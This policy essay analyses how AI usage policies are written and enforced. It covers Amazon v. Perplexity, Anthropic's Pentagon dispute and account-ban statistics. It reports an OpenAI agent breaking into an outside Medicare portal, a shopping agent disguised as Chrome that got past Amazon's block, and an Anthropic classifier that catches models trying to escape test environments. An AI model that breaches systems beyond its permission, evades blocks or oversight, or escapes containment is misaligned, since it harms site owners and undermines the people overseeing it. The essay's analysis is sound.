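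If the building firm's agent had broken into the Medicare portal, the firm would have violated OpenAI's ban on breaching other people's systems, and OpenAI could have closed the firm's account. The usage policy doesn't help when OpenAI's own agent breaks in, because it binds customers and only OpenAI can enforce it. Anthropic's policy covers "anyone who submits inputs" to its products, which might include its own researchers, but Anthropic would have to enforce the policy against itself. The owner of the affected website cannot enforce either policy.

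The law fills only part of this gap. According to Fortune (2026), no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, within 15 days in most cases and two days in the worst. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident but would not say when, so outsiders can't tell whether the report was on time. These reports also go to the AI Office, not to the owners of websites that agents have broken into.

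After the wiki incident, OpenAI acknowledged that there was no "clear standard for how to report misalignment", meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It has since promised to disclose unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. It is also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. These promises are useful, but OpenAI still decides which incidents qualify and can change the terms.

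Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes using a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and suspicious ones, to detect models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reach the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This avoids approval fatigue because people deal only with the cases it flags, but it can't stop an attempt it doesn't recognise.

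Developers can't always follow the rules that apply to their customers, because a safety team may have to tell a model to attack a computer to learn whether it would. No usage policy would let an ordinary customer do that without the owner's permission. But this need justifies an exemption only for attacks on the developer's own test systems. It doesn't justify weaker containment, and it doesn't affect how soon a developer should warn the people affected.

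A developer could publish a short policy for its own agents that names the executive responsible for them and sets a deadline, perhaps 72 hours after discovery, for telling the owner of any outside system they enter. The policy should also commit the developer to handing over its records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends deciding in advance which records developers and deployers should keep and give to investigators on request. The owner of a hacked portal may be able to see which files somebody opened, but the records of the agent's instructions and the steps that led it there are on the developer's computers.

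## Amazon v. Perplexity: whose permission an agent needs

OpenAI's agent had no permission from the Medicare portal's owner to open the portal's non-public files. Perplexity's shopping agent is a harder case because Amazon's customers let it into their accounts, although Amazon has told Perplexity to keep it out. In March 2026 a federal judge in California sided with Amazon, and in August an appeals court sided with Perplexity. Neither ruling settled whether a website may block an agent that a customer has sent.

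### How Comet got into the store

Perplexity, an AI startup, released a browser called Comet in 2025. It works much like Google Chrome but has an optional agent, the Assistant. The appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Judge Smith, 2026), describes how the Assistant shops. It takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

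The two companies had already clashed over an earlier service. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, Perplexity was placing customers' orders in November 2024 through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, and it agreed to stop. Comet used the customers' own accounts instead. Browsers send websites a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software making each request. Amazon says that Comet's string named Google Chrome, which made it hard to tell the agent from a person.

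Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it, according to the complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string to get past the barrier. On 31 October, Amazon gave Perplexity until Monday 3 November to identify its agent and respect Amazon's decisions about it. Perplexity publicly called the threat bullying (Insurance Journal, 2025), and Amazon sued on 4 November.

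Amazon presented this as a demand for transparency. But before Comet's release, it had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store. An honest label would have made Comet easier to block, so Perplexity had little reason to add one.

### Inherited permission and the right to refuse

Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. In Perplexity's view, a customer may browse, choose and pay, so software that does these things for her needs no further consent. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout. It also accused Amazon of suppressing a rival that undermines its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*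 (2026). Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025.

Amazon argues that a business may decide which intermediaries it deals with. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which operate openly and accept a restaurant's or airline's decision not to work with them. It also says Comet may miss the best price or delivery option, and that attackers could trick it into handing over customers' data.

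Perplexity's argument has a weakness even if a user's permissions do pass to her agent, because she can't pass on more than she has, and her permission to use Amazon comes with conditions, including rules on agents. Amazon's comparison to delivery apps is also imperfect. A delivery app usually deals with the restaurant as a business, which is closer to Perplexity's 2024 service than to a customer using software in her own account.

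### The claim under hacking law

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and California's equivalent. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", so the customer's permission alone was not enough. Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case about a company that let people see their contacts from several social networks in one place. The appeals court held the company liable because it kept generating messages on Facebook,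 with its users' consent, after Facebook told it to stop.

The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems. It also required Perplexity to delete the customer data its agents had collected there, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Judge Chesney delayed the order for a week, and the appeals court then suspended it pending the appeal.

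### Why the appeals court disagreed

On 4 August three judges of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. They held that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so it needed no authorisation under this law. They did not decide whether Amazon could withhold its permission.

The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person or an organisation, and the Assistant is neither, so they asked whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers. The user's browser requests the pages from Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots and send back instructions. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help.

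*Power Ventures* didn't change the judges' minds, because the court in that case had assumed access without discussing it. The judges also applied the rule that courts resolve ambiguities in a criminal law against liability. They added that if Perplexity were committing a crime, its customers might be guilty of helping it. Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that example didn't involve Amazon.

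The decision depends heavily on where the browser runs. If another company's agent used a browser on that company's own servers, those servers would request Amazon's pages directly, which Perplexity's servers did not do. Two agents could therefore make the same clicks in the same account, and only one developer would have a good defence. This distinction makes sense under a law against unauthorised access to computers, but it has little to do with what worries Amazon or its customers.

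The judges stressed that they were ruling on "narrow facts". They left open whether Perplexity would be liable if a different record showed that it controlled the Assistant more closely, and whether Amazon could sue it for other wrongs. They noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) therefore describes the protection for AI developers as only potential.

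### Amazon turns to its terms

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports, and the case continued in the lower court.

Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The accusation could be important if it concerns how Comet reaches Amazon's store, because the August ruling rests on Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon's directly.

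Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. Muse's users saw a message saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had refused to remove Amazon from Muse. It says the agent can use passwords without seeing them.

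Amazon could more easily bring a contract claim against a customer than against Perplexity. The customer accepted Amazon's terms, but Perplexity may argue that it never did. Henderson and Lemley similarly point out that a developer's terms don't bind people who never accepted them. Amazon might reply that Perplexity accepted the terms when Perplexity managed its own accounts in 2024. Amazon could also argue that Perplexity induces customers to break their contracts, as Nippon Life says ChatGPT induced Dela Torre to break a settlement.

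Suing customers would be bad for business, but Amazon can close their accounts. According to ConductAtlas, Amazon's terms have required private arbitration for most disputes with customers since 2 September 2026. Courts may therefore have few chances to decide whether the rules on agents are fair to the people who use agents.

### Three ways to write the rule

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) define an agent as software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone. An agent may access the store only if it identifies itself in every request and Amazon hasn't asked it to stay away. It may not imitate human typing, solve tests meant to tell people from computers, or get around a block. It must also answer truthfully if asked whether it is human. The wording was unchanged in August 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*.

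The definition is broad enough that it arguably covers a browser that fills in an address at checkout, since the browser is taking semi-autonomous action for the customer. Perplexity's comparison with Safari is therefore also an argument against Amazon's clause, because Amazon presumably doesn't want Safari to identify itself as an agent. Limiting the definition to software that chooses which pages to open or what to buy would exclude browsers that only fill in forms.

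eBay starts from the opposite default and forbids automated access unless it has given express permission. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* compares the old and new wording. The old clause already covered robots and "other automated means". The new one adds that these include buy-for-me agents, bots driven by language models, and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review". A shopper might conclude that her agent is allowed if she approves each order. That is probably wrong, because the words about human review seem to qualify only the last item, and the agent is still a bot driven by a language model. The permission that matters is eBay's, and MediaPost's *eBay Blocks 3rd-Party Agents, Eyes New Attribution Models* names OpenAI as a company that has it.

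Anthropic, Claude's developer, prohibits using it to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". This clause doesn't depend on who "accesses" a computer, so a customer whose Claude agent evades a block can't use the August ruling as a defence. The clause also applies to users whom the website might struggle to sue.

The drawback is that Anthropic ends up enforcing rules it didn't write. Amazon's licence for shoppers excludes any "collection and use of any product listings, descriptions, or prices". If every breach of a site's terms counted as circumvention, someone who asked Claude to list the prices of five kettles on Amazon could lose their Claude account. Anthropic probably doesn't intend that. It places the clause under "fraudulent, abusive, or predatory practices", and "circumvent" suggests deliberately evading a restriction. The clause would be clearer if it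 prohibited bypassing a block and disguising an agent from a site that requires agents to identify themselves. That would cover what Amazon accuses Perplexity of without prohibiting the kettle request.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a woman asks a shopping agent built on Claude to buy a kettle on Amazon for no more than $40. The table shows how her instructions and both companies' rules apply to each step.

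| Step | Her permission | Amazon's terms | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the store | Yes | Allowed if it names itself and Amazon hasn't asked it to stay away | Posing as an ordinary browser is probably circumvention |
| It signs in to her account | Yes, if she gave it her login for this | She is responsible for everything done under her account | She is responsible for the agent she deploys |
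| Amazon shows a test meant for people | She would like it to continue | It may not solve the test | Solving it circumvents a guardrail |
| It finds a kettle for $46 | No, the price is over her limit | No objection | Its guidance on agents rules out unauthorised payments |
| It orders another for $38 | Yes | Allowed if it has followed the rules so far | Allowed on the same condition |

At the third step, the agent has the woman's permission but not Amazon's. It should stop and give her the page so she can pass the test and finish the purchase herself. At the fourth step, Amazon would sell the kettle, but she hasn't agreed to the price. The agent needs both permissions at every step because either can end partway through the purchase.

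The woman may not know what is in her agent's user-agent string. If the company that built the agent disguised it, the company is the one that can fix this, and Anthropic would do better to act against the company's account than against hers. Her position is different if she has seen Amazon's message about unauthorised agents and tells the agent to try again.

On eBay, the purchase would fail at the first step unless eBay had approved the agent, even if she had approved the price.

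### Writing both permissions into a policy

An organisation that lets its staff use agents can't assume the August ruling protects it. The ruling concerned one product and two computer-access laws, and a website can still block the agent or close the account. Cooley suggests that websites draft explicit terms if they want to keep agents from making purchases, so more sites may adopt clauses like Amazon's.

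The building firm has already sorted its agent's actions by risk. Its rule for outside websites might read:

> The office agent may act on an outside website only if the employee instructing it is authorized to take that step in that account and the site does not forbid agents. The agent identifies itself wherever the site requires it. If the site blocks the agent, tells it to leave, or presents a test to check that the user is human, the agent stops and the employee may finish the task by hand. The office manager lists the sites whose terms she has checked, and the agent uses only those.

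The second condition is worded "does not forbid" because many small suppliers will have no rule on agents, and requiring written consent from all of them would make the agent nearly useless. The manager still has to read the terms carefully, because an old ban on "automated means", like eBay's, can cover an AI agent without mentioning AI. If the firm uses a supplier every week, she could ask for permission. A timber merchant who wants the firm's orders can agree in a short email, which is safer than relying on the manager's own reading of an unclear clause.

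Requiring agents to stop when blocked gives large websites considerable power. Amazon can turn away other companies' agents while offering its own, and customers may lose a tool that would have found them a lower price elsewhere. The appeals judges thought an injunction against Perplexity would "impair consumer choice". But letting shoppers' agents pretend to be people doesn't solve that problem, because a thief with a stolen password could disguise an agent the same way. A better rule would require agents to identify themselves and require large stores that run their own agents to admit rival agents that meet the same published security standards. Only a legislature or a competition authority could impose the second requirement.

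## Anthropic and the Pentagon: limits on military use

Anthropic had much less power over the Pentagon than Amazon has over its customers, whose accounts it can close if they break its rules. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on prohibiting its use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Two courts have since disagreed about that label, but neither decided whether a supplier may set such limits.

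### From the contract to the blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026 the terms for military users were looser than Anthropic's general policy, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude, so it had to trust the Pentagon to keep to the contract.

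The Pentagon accepted these limits at first, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while discussing a new platform for military staff, it told the company to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing any lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

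On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

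### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's measures while her case continued, but she did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court considered the financial risk to one company less important than the military's freedom to choose its AI during a war. MeriTalk reported that this excluded Anthropic from defence contracts but let it work with other agencies.

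The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
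| Did the government punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Set aside | Upheld |

The courts drew different conclusions from the same events. The opinion quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) notes that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without losing government business. The Pentagon acted only when the company rejected its clause. Lin answered a similar argument by noting that the two limits had been in force for two years and nobody had called them a risk. The Pentagon first did so after the dispute reached the press, and it complained in its memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A day after the designation, the official who wrote that memo emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

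Lin's account better explains how harsh the measures were. A refused clause is a good reason to buy from someone else, but not to tell contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. The refused clause is a more natural explanation for the narrower exclusion that the D.C. Circuit was reviewing.

The court's reading of the 2018 Act is more worrying for other suppliers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic said it could not switch off a model the Pentagon was already using. The majority answered that the Pentagon would need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains them.

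Every AI developer does the same. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Neomi Rao, one of the two judges in the majority, used the same phrase at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On this reading, the Pentagon could probably exclude any developer it stopped trusting. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, would have limited the Act to deliberate subversion. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk a designation.

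On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would.

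Meanwhile, the Pentagon removed Claude. Its chief information officer had ordered the removal to be completed within 180 days, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the last stage. The department has since said it no longer uses Anthropic's products. A win for Anthropic on rehearing would not bring Claude back, because even Lin called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

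Both courts therefore assumed that Anthropic could refuse the clause and that the Pentagon could then stop buying from it. They disagreed about what further action the government could take.

### What makes a weapon "fully autonomous"

Lin's order calls the first limit "lethal autonomous warfare", while Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* calls it a ban on "fully autonomous weapons". A Pentagon directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive doesn't prohibit such weapons but requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

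The table applies the ordinary meaning of Anthropic's limit to five invented uses.

| What Claude does | What a person does | Does the limit prohibit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks 300 possible targets | Approves each strike | No |
| Steers a drone to a vehicle | Chooses the vehicle | Probably not |
| Chooses vehicles in a set area and attacks them | Has ten seconds to cancel each attack | Unclear |
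| Does the same after the drone loses radio contact | Launches the drone | Yes |
| Shoots down incoming missiles | Switches the system on | Unclear |

The third use is autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, because the operator can cancel an attack but doesn't have to approve it. A contractor could still argue that the ability to cancel means the weapon isn't "fully" autonomous. The missile defence system needs no human approval for each shot, but its targets aren't people, so it may not be "lethal". A contract should settle both cases, because a crew under missile attack has no time to clarify its terms.

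The first use is the most important because it is clearly allowed. If the officer spends 20 seconds on each target, he can approve all 300 in 100 minutes, making every decision himself but perhaps doing little more than clicking.

In June 2026 Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International blames the United States for the strike and says it killed 156 people, including 120 children. Amodei said such use would not have violated Anthropic's limits. This is consistent with the wording of the limit, which concerns who makes the final decision and doesn't require anyone to check that the information behind it is correct.

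Anthropic sets a standard for the review of an insurer's refusals, but Lin's order mentions no similar standard for the officer's review. Anthropic could have asked for one without claiming any say over which targets to attack. For example, the contract could have required the officer to see the evidence for each target, the date of that evidence and any sign of civilians nearby.

### Whether analysing bought data is surveillance

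Anthropic's second limit depends on the meaning of "mass surveillance". Suppose an agency buys the phone locations of two million Americans from a data broker and asks Claude to list everyone who attended three protests. The agency has tapped no phones, and its lawyers may conclude that it needs no warrant because it bought the data. Claude's work would count as mass surveillance if the term includes analyzing data to find out what people do, but not if it means only collecting the data.

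The second reading fits Anthropic's reasons for the limit much better. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The data was always for sale, but nobody had enough analysts to trace two million people's movements. A limit that covered only collection would not solve this problem.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is clearer on this point. Days after signing it, OpenAI announced added wording that bars deliberately tracking Americans, including through personal data the government has bought. But the ban applies to "intentional" surveillance, so it may not cover an agency that learns about thousands of Americans while searching for a foreign suspect.

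The word "mass" has no obvious threshold either. A search for one named suspect isn't mass surveillance and a search through two million people is, but a contract has to say something about the 400 people who visited one mosque. A better clause would use individual suspicion instead of a number:

> The customer may not use the model to track or profile people in the United States who are not individually under investigation, whether the customer collected, bought or already held the data.

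This would prohibit both the protest list and the mosque list. It would also stop an agency from using Claude to search everyone's travel records for an unknown spy, which is a real drawback. The agency could ask Congress or a court to authorise such searches, and the contract could allow them once either did.

Foreigners get no protection from a limit on surveillance "of Americans", whereas Anthropic's general ban on biometric tracking protects everyone.

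### How both companies make exceptions for governments

Anthropic's general policy is far stricter than the military terms were. It bans using Claude to design weapons and bars police departments from asking it which of two burglary suspects to question. The military terms apparently allowed an officer to ask Claude which building to bomb, as long as the officer made the decision.

Anthropic can agree to such terms because its policy lets it tailor restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers, if it considers the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. OpenAI's policy prohibits national security and intelligence uses unless the company has reviewed and approved them. Both approaches are flexible, but they put the real rules in contracts that few people can read rather than in the published policy. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle,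 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue to get records about the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The companies could publish the exceptions they make and define the terms they use without revealing any military operation.

OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement hours after the government punished Anthropic, Huamani (2026) reports for the Associated Press. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected two principles, human responsibility for the use of force and a ban on domestic mass surveillance. These sound much like Anthropic's limits, but OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", and its published wording bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

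The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, but OpenAI says this wouldn't loosen their agreement because the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed. If OpenAI is right, the contract fixes a limit that the Pentagon had already chosen for itself. Anthropic wanted a limit that went beyond the Pentagon's rules.

OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards. In an internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater". That seems too harsh, since a filter may stop a forbidden request, whereas Anthropic had only the Pentagon's promise. But a filter can't detect how an officer will use a list of buildings. The filter also gives OpenAI more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had, which makes it harder to believe that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic mainly because it feared interruptions.

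### Who should set the limits

The best argument for the Pentagon is accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses the military but can't remove Amodei. Thayer (2026), speaking for a think tank close to Trump, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Commanders have to know before a mission that their software will do what they need.

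Anthropic gave the Pentagon some reason to worry about this. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with the company, said its leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception. If so, it was a bad proposal, because nobody should have to ask a software company for permission during an attack. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Media reports linked his complaint to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the blacklisting, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

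The best argument for Anthropic is that a manufacturer may decline to sell its product for a job it considers unsafe. A crane maker can refuse to let a customer lift people with a crane built for steel, even if no law forbids it. Amodei said some uses were "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". Anthropic trains Claude and studies how it fails, so the Pentagon had good reason to take his warning seriously.

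This argument supports only a temporary limit. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, and it could have agreed with Anthropic on the tests Claude must pass before controlling a weapon. They could also have listed exceptions in advance, such as shooting down missiles, so that nobody needed to call Anthropic.

Surveillance raises a different concern because Claude may be too good at it. Anthropic's objection is partly moral, and here the argument for leaving the decision to elected governments seems stronger. But Congress passed the existing laws before anyone could trace millions of people with AI, and it never voted to let agencies do so. In practice, "lawful" often means what the department's own lawyers consider lawful, and the people under surveillance may not find out in time to challenge it. A new statute would be a much more legitimate way to decide the matter than leaving it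 to either Hegseth or Amodei.

The Pentagon has said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It would therefore give up little by accepting the limits, but a later defence secretary could have other intentions, which is a reason for Anthropic to want the limits in writing.

Until Congress acts, the fairest rule is that either side may walk away. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to one. A supplier with rivals can only keep its own product out of a military operation, not veto the operation itself. The Pentagon's case would be much stronger if every leading developer imposed the same limits.

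If the Pentagon stops doing business with Anthropic, it can reasonably keep Claude out of what contractors build for the Pentagon, since Anthropic's terms would otherwise still apply through a subcontractor. Ending the relationship doesn't justify barring an aircraft manufacturer's accountants from using Claude.

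## How the rules are enforced

Anthropic can monitor its ordinary users, though it could not monitor the Pentagon, and OpenAI also monitors its ordinary users. Penalties for breaking the rules range from a warning to loss of the account. Some rules are much easier to monitor than others. Software can recognise a known image of child abuse, but a company can't tell from a chat whether a doctor checked a dose before the patient took it.

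### From a flag to a ban

Suppose a man asks ChatGPT about the layout of a town hall, and two days later asks how quickly the local police respond to alarms. A novelist could ask both questions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that a message may look harmless by itself and worrying as part of a pattern. The company's process has up to five steps:

1. **Detection.** Software flags the conversation. The tools include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images.
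2. **Human review.** A trained reviewer reads the flagged messages in context and considers the man's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation or pass it on for closer review.
3. **Sanction.** If the violation justifies a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close his other accounts and try to stop him from opening new ones.
4. **Referral.** Signs of serious real-world harm lead to a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.
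5. **Appeal.** The man can challenge the decision, and OpenAI checks whether it was right.

OpenAI may refer a case to the police even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a date. This flexibility is reasonable because few attackers type out a complete plan, but it also makes the police more likely to visit a harmless user, such as a novelist. OpenAI consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. It doesn't say how many people it has reported or how often the danger was real, so outsiders can't judge whether it has set the threshold well.

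Anthropic also relies on reports from users, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). The company can warn a user, throttle or limit their access, or suspend or terminate their account. It reports child sexual abuse material to the authorities, as well as cases in which a child may be in imminent danger of abuse.

For businesses that build on Claude, Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* links warnings to the amount of violating behaviour across the whole account. If a software company serves twelve hospitals through one account, misuse at one hospital counts against all of them. The company therefore has good reason to monitor its customers and to be able to tell Anthropic which of them caused the problem.

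A banned user appeals by logging in to the closed account and filling out a form. Opening a second account to get around the ban is a further violation.

### From "learn" to "suspect"

Until November 2026, Anthropic's policy allowed the company to act "if we learn that you have violated" the rules. As Rijo points out, it may now act "if we suspect that you may have violated" them. This lowers the standard of proof, at least on paper. The same sentence in the policy also adds warnings and limits to the list of sanctions.

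The old standard was probably always lower than it sounded, because automated detection rarely produces more than a suspicion. Suppose 1,000 of a million users break a rule, and a detector flags 95 percent of them along with 0.5 percent of everyone else. It flags 950 violators and 4,995 innocent users, so about 16 percent of the flags are correct. If a developer banned everyone flagged, most of the people it banned would be innocent, even though the detector classifies more than 99 percent of users correctly.

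Anthropic's wording allows it to impose any of its sanctions, including closing an account, on suspicion alone. Suspicion is enough to justify a warning, or a temporary limit while somebody reviews the case, but not closing the account of a business that depends on Claude. The company could keep "suspect" for the milder sanctions and promise that, except in emergencies, it will close an account only after finding a violation.

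### Blocked answers and verified users

Anthropic's previous policy allowed the company to block or change outputs "when inputs violate our Usage Policy", which implied that a user whose request was blocked had broken a rule. The current policy no longer implies this.

The change is fair because filters can't detect everything that makes a use legitimate. Anthropic allows security testers to use Claude to look for weaknesses in a system if the owner has authorised the work. But when a tester hired by a bank asks for code that exploits a flaw, the filter can't check the contract with the bank, and a criminal could easily claim to have one.

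Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, which give qualifying users access with adjusted safeguards. The company can then check who a user is once, instead of guessing from every prompt. Verification doesn't change what the policy forbids, so a verified security tester who attacks a bank without its permission still violates the policy. Verification does make such an attack easier, so Anthropic should keep monitoring verified accounts and watch for stolen ones.

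Verified access could also help independent researchers. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers, none of which had a comprehensive exemption for research. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against this research. Anthropic still requires researchers to get authorisation before testing Claude's guardrails, because its policy prohibits bypassing them.

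### Eleven million banned accounts

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. The table combines these figures with those that Anthropic (2025) published in February and August. The appeals figures for late 2025 are Anthropic's, as quoted by No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost their accounts.

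| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The rise in bans doesn't prove that misuse grew eightfold. Anthropic may have gained users, improved its detection or faced a wave of automated sign-ups, and one person can have many accounts banned. The total also includes bans for using Claude from an unsupported country or breaking the terms of service, so it doesn't show how many accounts broke the acceptable-use policy.

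The share of successful appeals is more worrying because it more than tripled. Anthropic made these decisions while its policy still used the stricter word "learn", which did not prevent tens of thousands of bans that the company later reversed. It may have reversed some of them to give users a second chance rather than to correct mistakes.

Anthropic reversed about 0.4 percent of its 11.4 million bans, but it is impossible to tell from these figures how many of the others were wrong or how many violators it never noticed. Applying the 10.6 percent to all the bans would give an almost certainly unreliable estimate of about 1.2 million wrongful ones. People who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal than spammers, who can open another account, but some innocent users probably gave up without appealing.

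Anthropic's figures on child safety are more detailed. In the same six months, the company sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such cases. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for previously unknown material produced 2,018. These numbers are clear because the law defines the material and investigators keep lists of known images.

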